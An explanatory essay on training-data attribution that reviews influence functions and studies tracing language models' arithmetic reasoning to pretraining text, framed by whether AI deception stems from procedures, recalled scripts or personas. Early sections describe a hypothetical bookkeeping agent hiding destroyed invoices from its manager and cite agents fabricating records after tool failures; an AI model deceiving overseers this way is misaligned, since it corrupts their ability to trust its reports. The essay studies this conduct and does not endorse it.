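# Whether language models reason and deceive by general procedures or by recalled text

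## What it means to trace an output to training text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, which it learns to do from an enormous body of human writing. It may produce an output by a method that would work equally well on other cases, or it may reproduce something from its training text. For simple mathematics, researchers have begun to find out which by tracing outputs back to training documents. The documents that most influence these outputs usually show how to do that kind of problem and seldom contain the answer. It is harder to say whether the same holds when a model deceives its users, resists being shut down or schemes against its developers, and there is much less direct evidence.

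The tracing goes by the name of training-data attribution: estimating which training documents contributed to a given output of a model.

### Training, documents and queries

Developers build a chat assistant in two broad stages. In pretraining, they give the model the opening of a document, such as a news article or forum thread, and adjust its internal numbers (parameters) so that it predicts the continuation better. This can teach the model procedures as well as wording. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned the algorithm for long multiplication. In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing the replies they want.

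Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. For OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of pretraining text, 34 billion from an intermediate stage and 1.6 billion from post-training. Post-training therefore supplies about one token in 3,000, although it is the stage developers use to shape the assistant's behavior directly.

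A "document" in this research is usually just a slice of training text. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used slices of 512 tokens, somewhat less than a page. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did the same when they traced the mathematical reasoning of Cohere's Command R models. A query is the prompt together with the model's completion. Researchers hold the exact words of the completion fixed and ask which documents made those words more likely. If the prompt is "What is 23 × 4?" and the model writes that 20 × 4 is 80, that 3 × 4 is 12 and that the total is 92, the steps before the final answer are its reasoning trace, and they count as part of the completion.

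### A mistake hidden from the manager

An example helps separate the possible explanations of a deceptive output. Suppose a company uses a model as a bookkeeping agent, and overnight the model overwrites forty customer invoices with blank ones. When the manager asks in the morning how the job went, the model replies that every invoice went through without trouble.

The reply is a strategic output, meaning one that serves a goal (here, staying out of trouble) by affecting what others believe or do. It is deception because it works by causing a false belief. Real agents have done similar things. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that gave confident answers even though their tools had failed and their logs recorded that they had found nothing. In the worst cases they fabricated whole medical records or policy reports, saved them under the filenames the user had asked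 for, and then worked from them as if they were the downloaded originals. Such logs show what the agents did, but not where the behavior came from.

The bookkeeping model may have applied a procedure, a way of reaching a result that works for many cases. Roughly, it would work out what the manager can check, find a statement that would satisfy her and that she could not easily disprove, and send it. If she had access to the overnight log, the same procedure would produce a different message, perhaps a partial confession. Training text can teach a procedure by describing it in general or by showing worked examples, and Ruis and colleagues count both kinds of text.

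Alternatively, the model may have followed a script, meaning that it reproduced a specific sequence of events or moves from a training text with the details changed. For example, the pretraining data might include a story in which a junior clerk loses a ledger, tells his employer that all is well and then worries for the rest of the chapter. The model could produce its reply by replacing the ledger with invoices and the employer with a manager. Retrieval is the production of an answer or a script that specific training documents already contain.

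A third explanation is the expected character, meaning the kind of agent a model predicts it should speak and act as in a given context. Researchers often call this a persona, a term that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes as vague and defines as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. On this account, the model wrote what a certain type of employee would write, such as one who is eager to please and afraid of being replaced. This could happen even if no training document contained a cover-up.

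A model's deception could come from a general procedure, a recalled script, or a character it is playing, and these explanations can overlap. A script with enough of its details changed starts to resemble a procedure, and a model playing a cunning character still needs some procedure for deceiving. But each explanation predicts that different training text influenced the output. If the model is using a procedure, documents about many unrelated deceptions should influence the output, and the same documents should do so again in the next case. If it is recalling a script, the output should trace to a few recognizable stories. If it is playing a character, the output should trace to text about that sort of person or machine, including passages where nobody is lying.

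### The counterfactual behind an influence score

The direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to delete it, retrain the model from scratch and see whether the output has become less likely. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) calls this prohibitively expensive. OLMo 2, for example, has about three billion training documents, and testing each one would require a separate training run.

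Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the answer from the one finished model. Imagine that every document carries a weight in training. Turn up the weight of one document very slightly, and the best-fitting parameters shift a little, which in turn makes the completion a little more or less likely. The influence score estimates that last change. As a formula,

$$\text{influence}(x) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x,\theta)$$

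Here θ is the trained model's parameters and *x* is the document. *L*(*x*, θ) is the loss on the document, which is high when the model predicts it badly. The gradient of the loss, ∇*L*, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The minus sign appears because training on the document moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The function *f* is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, so the query gradient, ∇*f*, lists which parameter changes would make the completion more likely. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parameter change from the document in directions where the overall loss would rise steeply, but not where the loss is nearly flat. The score is positive if the resulting change points the same way as the query gradient.

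The arithmetic is easy to follow in a model with a single parameter, θ. Suppose the training set is the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on each number is half its squared distance from θ. The best fit is the mean, 3. Without the 6, the best fit would be 2.

The gradient of the loss on the 6 is θ − 6, which is −3. The curvature is 1. The quantity of interest is θ itself, so its gradient is also 1, and the influence is −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3. This is the rate at which θ changes per unit of weight on the 6. Each of the four numbers has a weight of ¼ in the average, so removing the 6 changes its weight by −¼, and the predicted change in θ is −¼ × 3 = −0.75. The formula therefore predicts a new mean of 2.25, while refitting to 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

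The estimate has the right direction but only three quarters of the right size. It falls short because it assumes the mean keeps changing at the rate it does when all four numbers count in full. The mean actually moves faster as the 6 loses weight, because the total weight shrinks. When a second 6 is added, the formula overestimates the change, predicting a mean of 3.75 where refitting gives 3.6.

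When one of *n* numbers is removed, the formula estimates the change in the mean by dividing the gap between that number and the mean by *n*, but the exact change requires dividing by *n* − 1. This error is negligible in a corpus of billions of documents. Language models introduce worse errors because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss surface has no single lowest point that retraining would return to. A score therefore describes small changes near the finished model and may differ from what full retraining would give.

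### Making the calculation fit a large model

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, with 52 billion parameters, it would have more than 10²¹ entries, making it impossible to store or invert. So they used an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC.

EK-FAC treats the layers of the network as independent, which leaves one block of the table per layer. It builds each block from two much smaller tables, one recording how the layer's inputs vary together and the other doing the same for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block would have a trillion entries, while the two small tables have two million in total. The small tables also supply a set of axes, and the "eigenvalue correction" measures the curvature afresh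 along each one. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes the remaining calculation as rotating each layer's gradient onto those axes, rescaling it by the inverse of the curvature and rotating it back. A small damping term keeps the rescaled values from becoming extremely large in directions where the curvature is close to zero. Researchers estimate the curvature once per model and reuse it for every query. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists a successor called ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC as the starting point for an iterative calculation and gets more accurate results with less tuning.

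Tracing an output still requires computing a gradient for every candidate document, and doing that for a whole corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining did. Researchers therefore process many queries in one pass and search only a sample of the corpus. Ruis and colleagues searched 5 million documents, and Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million in most of their experiments. A document outside the sample gets no score, even if it strongly influenced the output.

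Raw scores are also hard to compare between queries. On the scale these researchers use, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the entire completion by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely. A long completion has more log-probability to gain than a short one, so it could seem to depend heavily on its sources merely because it is long. Ruis and colleagues therefore divide each score by the completion's information content, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A completion with a probability of one in a thousand has an information content of about 6.9 nats. If a document adds 0.1 to the log-probability of both a 5-nat answer and a 50-nat reasoning trace, its score is 0.02 per nat for the answer and 0.002 per nat for the trace.

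Document length also distorts the ranking, because long, repetitive passages tend to have large gradients and crowd the top. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with factual questions on a model of 8 billion parameters. When they scaled all gradients to the same magnitude, the share of facts with a supporting passage among the top ten documents rose from 1.5% to 39%. But this scaling can favor very short texts, where one mention of a name carries a lot of weight. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found that 22% of the top sentences in their own rankings for facts had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

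### Three signs in a ranking

Once researchers have ranked training documents by their influence on a model's output, they can check whether the answer appears in the documents near the top. Anthropic argues that if a model splices together passages from its training set, the influential documents should include thoughts nearly identical to those in the output.

Finding the answer in the traced text is good evidence of retrieval, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence against retrieval. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that support particular facts, then examined the facts that the models learned only when those sentences were included. Of the top ten sentences for these facts, 19% mentioned both halves of the fact (Paris and France, say) and 66% mentioned only one. A model can't work out the capital of France by a general procedure, so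 a missing answer doesn't show that it used one. These experimental models were tiny by current standards. Chang and colleagues found that influential documents state the relevant fact more often as models grow and train for longer, but a missing answer still needs support from other evidence.

Some evidence for a general procedure can also come from finding that the same documents influence many queries of one kind. Researchers score each document's influence on two queries and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the documents that help with 23 × 4 help about as much with 31 × 6, they are probably not helping by containing either answer. Shared wording or layout could also produce a correlation, so the test needs control queries that look similar but require no reasoning. It also needs a clear definition of "one kind". In arithmetic, that means the same operation on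 different numbers. It is much less obvious whether hiding lost invoices and hiding a failed laboratory test belong to one kind.

The remaining sign is how concentrated the influence is. Recitation should depend heavily on a few documents, while a general method should draw a little from each of very many. Two measures are relevant, the strength of individual documents and the share of total influence that the top documents hold, and one can be high while the other is low. For a model of 22 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of documents held between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. But in the eight queries whose scores they plotted for their largest model, no document scored above 1. The completions carried far more than 1 nat of information, so no single document came close to accounting for a whole completion.

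The three signs are separate measurements, and in the Command R study they disagreed. The search for answers and the correlations both suggested that the models used procedures for reasoning. But in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the influence for reasoning than for facts, the reverse of what one would expect. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times before it memorizes it, which would spread the influence over more documents. They also say the result could be noise.

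### Shaping an output and matching it

Tracing an output to training text means finding the training sources that led the model to produce it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this contributive attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They separate it from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support the output, whether or not the model trained on them. The crudest test for linking an output to a source is exact match, which checks only whether the same words occur in both.

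The great advantage of matching is speed. OLMoTrace, the system that Liu and colleagues built, searches all 3.2 billion of an OLMo model's training documents and returns verbatim matches in about four and a half seconds. In one demonstration, the model solved a combinatorics problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one line of the solution word for word in the post-training data. The line calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10. The match doesn't show that the model copied the line, because standard notation leaves little freedom in how to write it, and a model that could do the calculation would produce the same string. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause.

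The text that states a fact may not be the text that taught it to the model. Chang and colleagues compared their gradient method with BM25, a standard keyword search, on the model's entire pretraining corpus. Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, placing at least one in the top ten for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for the gradient method. They then gave the finished model one further training step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Passages from the keyword search raised it by 0.83% on average, and those from the gradient method by 2.11%. Many of the more influential passages mentioned only one of the names involved, or made a certain type of answer more likely in general. Researchers test attribution methods in both ways, and a method can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other. *Elucidating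 the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes tests that measure how well the scores predict the behavior of retrained models, and others that check whether known supporting text ranks highest.

For the bookkeeping model, a text search would surely find the sentence "everything went through without a problem", mostly in honest emails. Worledge and colleagues propose a stricter criterion for memorization, which requires a source to match the output exactly and to have strongly influenced it. But if the model took a whole plot from one story and changed the details, its output would fail the exact-match requirement. For deception, someone therefore has to read the influential documents and judge how closely they resemble the output.

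## The evidence that mathematical reasoning draws on procedures

Ruis and colleagues read the documents that influenced a model's reasoning on simple mathematics and judged what they contributed. They released the study in November 2024 and presented it in April 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Later researchers studying where a model's reasoning comes from have mostly built on this work or disputed it.

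The traditional way to check that a model has learned a method is to keep the test questions out of its training data. Developers can no longer guarantee this, because benchmark questions and paraphrases of them appear throughout the trillions of tokens they train on. Laura Ruis and her colleagues instead worked backward from the models' outputs. According to a blog post by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), Ruis, who led the project, expected to find the models reusing answers they had already seen, but the results suggested that they mostly were not.

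### Two models and 200 rankings

The study used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion (7B) and 35 billion (35B) parameters, which had the same training data. The researchers sampled 5 million documents from this data, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They took six documents from every training batch so that the sample would reflect both the mix of text and the order in which the models saw it.

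Of each model's 100 queries, 40 required reasoning, 40 required a fact, and 20 were controls that resembled the others but required neither. Ranking 5 million documents for all 200 queries took a billion comparisons between gradients.

The reasoning queries came from three tasks. The 7B model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the 35B model solved linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. Both models also answered the same 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points. The researchers wanted tasks that a model got right at least 80% of the time, so the mathematics was very easy. The 35B model reached 80% on linear equations only when the answer was positive and the unknown was called x. For the factual queries, the researchers chose 20 questions that each model got right and 20 that it got wrong.

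They also tested whether their influence scores identify text that affects the model's performance. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark that often requires counting or subtraction. Then they removed the 2,000 examples with the highest scores and trained again. Accuracy fell to 38%, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 examples at random. This is encouraging, but it covers only fine-tuning, because the same test on pretraining data would have taken far too much compute.

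### A slope question and a JavaScript function

One query asks for the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47). Among the documents that ranked highly for slope queries was a short JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line from two points. Here are the 7B model's reasoning trace and the function side by side:

| | Reasoning trace | JavaScript function |
|---|---|---|
| Points | (93, 28) and (74, 47) | (x1, y1) and (x2, y2) |
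| Change in x | 74 − 93 = −19 | x2 − x1 |
| Change in y | 47 − 28 = 19 | y2 − y1 |
| Slope | 19 / −19 = 1 / −1 | (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) |
| Extra steps | A needless step about reversing the line's direction, which leaves the answer at −1 | A check for vertical lines, and a calculation of where the line crosses the y-axis |

The function contains none of the numbers in the query, so the model can't have copied the answer from it. The function helps because its variables can stand for any numbers. For example, the same line of code gives −43 for the points (94, 62) and (95, 19) from another query. Training on the function makes a model more likely to subtract the y-coordinates, subtract the x-coordinates in the same order, and divide, whatever the points are. But the function doesn't show that 47 − 28 is 19, so the model has to learn subtraction from something else.

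Documents like this one were common near the top of the rankings. The researchers found 20 that show how to calculate a slope, seven in code and 13 in equations. At least one of them was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope queries with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. The 35B model's top 100 lists included fewer of these documents (8, compared with 18 for the 7B model) but included them more often (51 times, compared with 38).

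The results for the other tasks were less clear. Ruis and colleagues had a larger Cohere model, Command R+, label how each of the top 500 documents related to its query. For arithmetic, it labelled nearly half of them as doing similar operations on quite different numbers, which is consistent with the model learning a procedure from them. For linear equations, the most common label was for documents that contain equations without solving them, which show what a problem looks like but not how to solve it.

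### The same documents across different questions

The researchers took every pair of queries and correlated their influence scores across all 5 million documents. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

For the 35B model, two slope queries whose completions differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. The average correlation between pairs of factual queries was 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model. Different reasoning tasks were generally uncorrelated too, so text that helps with slopes doesn't seem to help with linear equations.

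The control queries test how much of this correlation comes from the questions looking alike. One of them gives the slope of a line as −22, asks for the slope, and adds the usual instruction to think step by step. The 7B model's slope queries had an average correlation of 0.32 with each other, but only 0.05 with this control.

Ruis and colleagues then applied a stricter test. For each type of query, they found the highest correlation with a query of another kind and used it as a threshold. For the 35B model's slope queries, the threshold was 0.30. They counted how many pairs within the type exceeded it:

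| Type of query | Pairs above the threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes, 35B | 138 of 190 | 73% |
| Slopes, 7B | 120 of 190 | 63% |
| Two-step arithmetic, 7B | 84 of 190 | 44% |
| Linear equations, 35B | 34 of 190 | 18% |
| Facts, 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.6% |
| Facts, 35B | 0 of 780 | 0% |

They concluded that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation between linear-equation queries. The evidence for a shared procedure is therefore good for slopes, fair for arithmetic and weak for linear equations.

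Layout affects the correlations even between slope queries. Two queries with the same steps and the same answer had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because one completion had fewer line breaks. Two control queries, which asked the model to repeat a stated number of kids on a bus or marbles in a jar, had a correlation of 0.38 even though they required no reasoning.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, found a much larger effect of this kind in fine-tuning data. They put the questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, including true/false and multiple choice, and compared the gradients. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had a similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while those from the same benchmark in two different types of format had a similarity of about zero.

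Kim and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a model's own completions to pretraining documents is a different task, so their result doesn't overturn the slope correlations. But it does point to a gap in the controls. The control about the slope of −22 removes both the calculation and most of the layout of a worked solution, because the completion does little more than repeat the number. Either change could have lowered the correlation. A cleaner control would keep the formula and the line breaks but require no calculation, or keep the calculation and change the layout completely.

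The overlap between queries also exists only within a single model. Ruis and colleagues compared each document's influence on the 7B model's completion with its influence on the 35B model's for the 36 prompts that both models answered, and found an average correlation of 0.02. Six of the slope documents reached the top 100 for both models, but across the whole sample the two models seem to have learned very different things from the same text.

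### Where the answers were

The researchers searched the top 500 documents (the top 0.01%) for each query to see whether any contained the answer. They used keywords and Command R+ to find candidates, then checked those by hand. For a reasoning query, they counted the answer as present even if its steps were scattered across several documents.

Ruis and colleagues found the answer for 55% of factual queries and 7.4% of reasoning queries with the 7B model, and for 30% and zero with the 35B model. They explain in the blog post that these percentages cover only the queries the model answered correctly, so the 7.4% is two queries out of 27. Only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, and those for the 35B model were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, so the drop from 55% to 30% doesn't mean that larger models retrieve less.

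Even the two reasoning hits may be coincidences. For (5 − 3) × 12, the document containing 5 − 3 = 2 ranked second. It is a worksheet on the order of operations, with the subtraction inside a longer expression. It was also in the top ten for more than half of the arithmetic queries, so it was probably influential for some other reason. By contrast, a pest-control company's page that says housefly larvae are called maggots ranked sixth for the question about housefly larvae and never reached the top ten for any other query.

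An answer can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample, so Ruis and colleagues also searched part of the rest of the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, they found the answer to at least one step in a document outside the top 500. For example, 5 + 4 = 9 appeared at rank 2,140, in the output of a program for solving a number puzzle. They found only one more complete answer, split between two documents. One ranked 896,542nd and the other 4,997,351st, near the bottom of the ranking, where documents make the completion less likely.

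This is good evidence about arithmetic with small numbers but weak evidence about everything else. For slopes and linear equations, the wider search found only three answers to individual steps that had not ranked highly. For the 35B model, the researchers found seven documents that contained the answer to any step, four of them in the top 0.02%. So the 35B model's score of zero may partly reflect how few answers the sample contained.

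Chang and colleagues showed that influence scores often miss the text that states a fact, so failing to find the arithmetic answers would be weak evidence on its own. The evidence is stronger because the same method, on the same sample, found the answers to about half of the factual questions that the 7B model could answer, but to almost none of the arithmetic questions.

### Weaker influence, but more concentrated

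A common summary of the study, that reasoning draws a little from many documents while a fact depends heavily on a few, is only partly right.

At a given rank, a document usually had less influence per nat on reasoning queries than on factual ones. The influence also varied less across reasoning queries, whereas for factual queries it depended more on whether the sample happened to include a strongly relevant document. Ruis and colleagues take both results as signs that reasoning relies on a more general set of documents.

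For the 35B model, the top documents had a weaker influence on reasoning than on facts, but they held a larger share of the total influence. For example, if the top 500 documents contributed 2 of 20 units of influence for a fact and 0.6 of 4 units for a slope calculation, their share would be 10% for the fact and 15% for the slope.

Within the top 500 documents, influence fell roughly as a power of rank, and only slightly faster for reasoning queries than for factual ones. For queries that the 35B model got right, the average exponent was −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts. At those rates, the 100th document has 19% of the top document's influence for a reasoning query and 23% for a factual one. The 7B model showed a smaller gap in the same direction, and only for queries it got right.

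The rankings offer some support for the researchers' tentative explanation that facts are more spread out because a model learns them through repetition. For the question about the tallest mountain, the documents at ranks 1, 4, 6 and 7 contained the height of Mount Everest. The pretraining data is also dominated by web pages and news, which are more likely to contain relevant facts than relevant mathematics, so useful documents may continue much further down a factual ranking.

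Their worry about noise comes from the reasoning query with the steepest ranking, which asks for the slope through (41, 23) and (18, 92). Its most influential document is a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse seen from Kiribati. Pages like this may rank highly only because their gradients are large, and nobody knows whether they influence the output. This was the only query with an unrelated document in first place, although irrelevant documents seemed more common in the 35B model's rankings than in the 7B model's. But noise should affect facts and slopes alike, so it doesn't easily explain a difference between them.

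The controls also make the result about strength harder to interpret. One control states the height of a mountain on the imaginary planet Zog and then asks for it. The model can answer from the prompt without recalling anything. Yet documents had more influence per nat, on average, on the control queries than on the reasoning queries, so high influence is not a reliable sign of recall. Worked solutions may get low scores for some other reason, such as their length or formulaic wording. The correlations and the contents of the documents are better evidence for procedures than either measure of how influence is distributed.

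### Code and question-and-answer sites

StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared among the top 50 documents that influenced reasoning 50 times as often as its share of the training data would predict for the 7B model, and 62 times as often for the 35B model. Other code appeared about twice as often as expected between ranks 5,000 and 50,000. For factual questions, code was under-represented, and Wikipedia appeared five or six times as often as expected in the top 50.

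The rankings don't establish that code teaches models to reason. Code and StackExchange were over-represented at the bottom of the rankings as well as the top, so they were also common among the documents that made the reasoning traces less likely. They were over-represented for the reasoning controls too, which involve no reasoning. Code clearly has a strong effect on this sort of output, but the rankings can't show whether a model would do better or worse without it. That would take a deletion experiment, such as the one in *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026).

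### Could the sample have missed the decisive documents?

Ruis and colleagues raise a possibility that would reverse their conclusion. The models may rely on specific documents when they reason, but those documents may be so rare that a random sample missed them. The top-ranked documents would then be only the most influential in a sample that had little influence overall.

A rough calculation shows that the sample could have missed the decisive documents. Suppose the whole corpus had a trillion tokens, so that the sample covered one document in 400. If each of the 60 reasoning queries depended on a different document that appears once in the corpus, the sample would contain 0.15 of these documents on average, and most likely none. But if each document appeared 100 times, the sample would contain about 15 copies on average. The alternative reading therefore works only if the decisive documents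 are rare.

The researchers doubt that documents missing from their sample were more influential than the ones they found, partly because the top documents are plainly relevant and partly because the sample contained answers to many steps that were not influential. The relevance of the top documents shows that procedures contributed something, but a missing document could still have contributed more. The point about answers applies mainly to arithmetic with small numbers.

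They also cite the correlations, which are highly significant. But with 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.003 would pass the significance level they report, so the size of a correlation is more informative than its significance. The correlations for slopes are large, but they describe only the sampled documents, and a model could use common procedures together with rare answers.

Their remaining reason is that the results don't hold for the control queries. The correlations mostly don't, which is evidence against similar wording having produced them. But this has little bearing on what the sample might have missed.

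Their strongest argument seems to be that it would be odd for a model to learn subtraction and multiplication of small numbers from rare documents, when examples are everywhere. The slope questions strengthen this argument. There are more than 100 million ways to choose two points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 100, and the models got about 80% or more of such questions right. No corpus is likely to contain worked solutions to more than a small fraction of them. But there are only about 10,000 individual subtractions, and most of them probably appear online many times. A model could therefore follow a general procedure for slopes while remembering that 47 − 28 is 19. Scores for the whole completion would not show this, because the digits are a small part of it.

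Sindlinger and colleagues raise a different objection, that studies of this kind never verify that the high-scoring documents matter because of the property the researchers are interested in. A page with the slope formula might help because of some other feature it shares with the query. They ran their retraining tests on grammatical constructions as well as facts, and the results depended on the construction. For their largest model, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the target when it was a phrase like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did when it was a reflexive such as "the boy hurt himself". Many of the sentences without the target were still relevant, such as one about a boy hurting his knee. By analogy, the slope documents probably contributed, but it isn't certain which of their features mattered.

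### What the study left out

The completions came from models that Cohere had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, but Ruis and colleagues traced them only to pretraining documents. They defend this by citing earlier work in which fine-tuning mainly strengthened existing abilities. However, the habit of setting out numbered steps could easily come from fine-tuning. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that hard mathematics problems improved coding and easy coding problems improved mathematics. Ruis and colleagues saw no such transfer between their tasks.

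Both studies leave out the attention layers, which move information from one part of a text to another. The approximation that makes influence scores practical to compute isn't properly defined for these layers, so Ruis and colleagues measured influence only through the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. This may be a serious omission for arithmetic. The numbers in a query had hardly any effect on the correlations, and the researchers suggest that the attention layers might handle the numbers. If so, the scores are better evidence of how a model learned to lay out a slope calculation than of how it learned to get the numbers right.

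The study also covers only three mathematical tasks, each with a standard method and one correct answer. Ruis and colleagues suggest studying inductive reasoning next. They claim that a model can, in principle, produce a reasoning trace by combining procedures from many documents. They don't deny that models sometimes retrieve their reasoning, especially when a benchmark question appears often in the training data. None of their queries gave the model a reason to mislead anyone, so extending the claim to deception requires a separate argument.

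## Which kinds of text teach a procedure

Ruis and colleagues counted both general descriptions and worked examples as procedural text. A model might also build a method from single facts that no document combines. For the bookkeeping model that hid its blank invoices, the general description could be an essay on how fraudsters reassure their victims. The worked examples could be emails, court transcripts and stories in which someone covers up a particular mistake. The single facts might be that managers seldom read overnight logs, or that a short, confident answer attracts few questions. Such facts need not mention lying, so a search for documents about deception would miss them.

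The experiments that separate these kinds of text deal with arithmetic, code and exam questions, so they can only suggest what text that teaches a procedure for deceiving would look like.

### Four ways to write out the same arithmetic

Lee and colleagues trained small models from scratch so that they could control which arithmetic the models saw. Half of the training text was web pages and half was synthetic arithmetic, which the researchers divided equally among four families. Here is how each family treats a problem that starts with 17, multiplies by 2 and adds 6:

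| Family | Training text |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | The problem in a fixed layout, then a marker, then the result of each step (34, 40) |
| Verbal procedures | Each step as a short English sentence that includes its result, such as "Multiply by 2 to get 34" |
| Code traces | x = 17, then x = x * 2, then x = x + 6, with the value of x noted after each operation |
| Primitive facts | 88 × 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418 |

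The primitive facts use the same operations on unrelated numbers, so they contain no examples of one step's result being used in the next.

The training problems covered five orders of operations but never addition followed by multiplication. The test had 200 problems in that order, such as starting with 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The main model, with 152 million parameters, solved all 200 problems a third of the way through training. Models trained on no arithmetic solved none.

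This is evidence that the models learned a procedure, but a narrow one. The training problems included subtraction followed by multiplication, which is very close to the order left out of training. The models also failed when they had to add or subtract a three-digit number after training only on numbers of up to two digits. None got more than 0.5% of these problems right.

### What happened when a family was missing

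The researchers then used family deletion, which means retraining after removing a whole kind of text. They went back to a point where the main model could solve only 17 of the 200 problems and continued training on 25,600 blocks of text, minus 3,200. Depending on the condition, the 3,200 blocks were one arithmetic family, web text, or a random selection. They ran each condition three times.

| Text removed | Problems solved in each run | Mean |
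|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 119, 126, 133 | 126 |
| Code traces | 137, 139, 141 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 142, 143, 146 | 143.7 |
| Random blocks | 143, 146, 155 | 148 |
| Web text | 161, 163, 165 | 163 |

Worked examples were the only family of text written in the format of the test, so the results don't establish that models learn procedures from worked examples and little else. Format strongly affected these models' scores. Some solved up to 99% of a set of problems written in symbols or in the wording they had trained on, but none solved more than 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. The models that scored zero may have been able to do the arithmetic but not to set it out as the test required. Their drop from 17 solved problems at the start would make sense if they had forgotten the layout. Testing them in the verbal or code format would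 help show whether they could do the arithmetic.

The result for primitive facts is more informative because they share neither the test format nor the chaining of steps. Removing them still did more damage than removing the code traces or the verbal procedures, both of which show complete solutions. In a model of 86 million parameters, worked examples and primitive facts ranked in the same order, but the effect of removing the facts was too small to rule out chance.

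Removing a family of text also changed the share of arithmetic in the training data, which complicates comparisons with random deletion. Removing an arithmetic family left that share at 42.9%, while random deletion left it at 50%. The small losses from removing code traces and verbal procedures could reflect this difference alone, and neither was statistically significant. The model did better without web text, probably because removing it raised the share of arithmetic to 57.1%.

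Ruis and colleagues had left open whether code helps a model to reason. In this experiment, models learned arithmetic almost as well without code traces of the problems, but not without earlier training on code. Lee and colleagues gave the same short arithmetic course to two of the smaller models, one already trained on code and the other on web text. The first solved 130 problems and the second solved 26. Training on code may therefore prepare a model to learn a procedure, even if the model learns that procedure from other text.

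### Checking the scores against retraining

In the same experiment, Lee and colleagues tested whether influence scores predict the effect of removing text. They used a method called MAGIC, which works backward through every update in a stretch of training to calculate how each block affected the model's loss on the test problems. They then removed random sets of blocks, retrained, and correlated the rankings of the predicted and actual changes in loss.

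The main model's correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99 over stretches of 100 training steps. Over the smaller model's whole training run, the calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to store, and a corrected version had correlations of only about 0.2. Comparing gradients at a single point in training takes less computation, but it did little better than chance. The resulting rankings put arithmetic near the top and web text near the bottom, which looked sensible enough that someone who read only the lists would probably have trusted them. This method is cruder than the influence functions that Ruis and colleagues used, so its failure doesn't discredit theirs, but it does show that a plausible ranking is weak evidence on its own.

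Even the accurate scores applied only to one training run. When the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new rankings of individual blocks had almost no correlation with the old ones, which makes it hard to identify the documents behind a deceptive output. The pattern across families was much more stable. Around the time the main model began to solve problems, worked examples and primitive facts were more than twice as common among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the training text as a whole. Ruis and colleagues had also found code at both ends of their rankings. Because a kind of text can have strong effects in both directions, only deleting it shows whether it helps overall.

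### Instructions without examples

None of the four families contains a general description. Even the "verbal procedures" work through particular numbers, unlike the JavaScript function for slopes, which applies to any two points. Cook, Sapora and colleagues, including Ruis, tested general descriptions directly in *Programming by Backprop* (2025).

Researchers fine-tuned models on the source code of short, made-up Python functions. For some functions, the training data also included example inputs and outputs. For the others, the model saw only the code, and the researchers later asked it for the output on a given input without showing it the code again. In one comparison, training on a single piece of code worked about as well as training on 100 examples of what it does.

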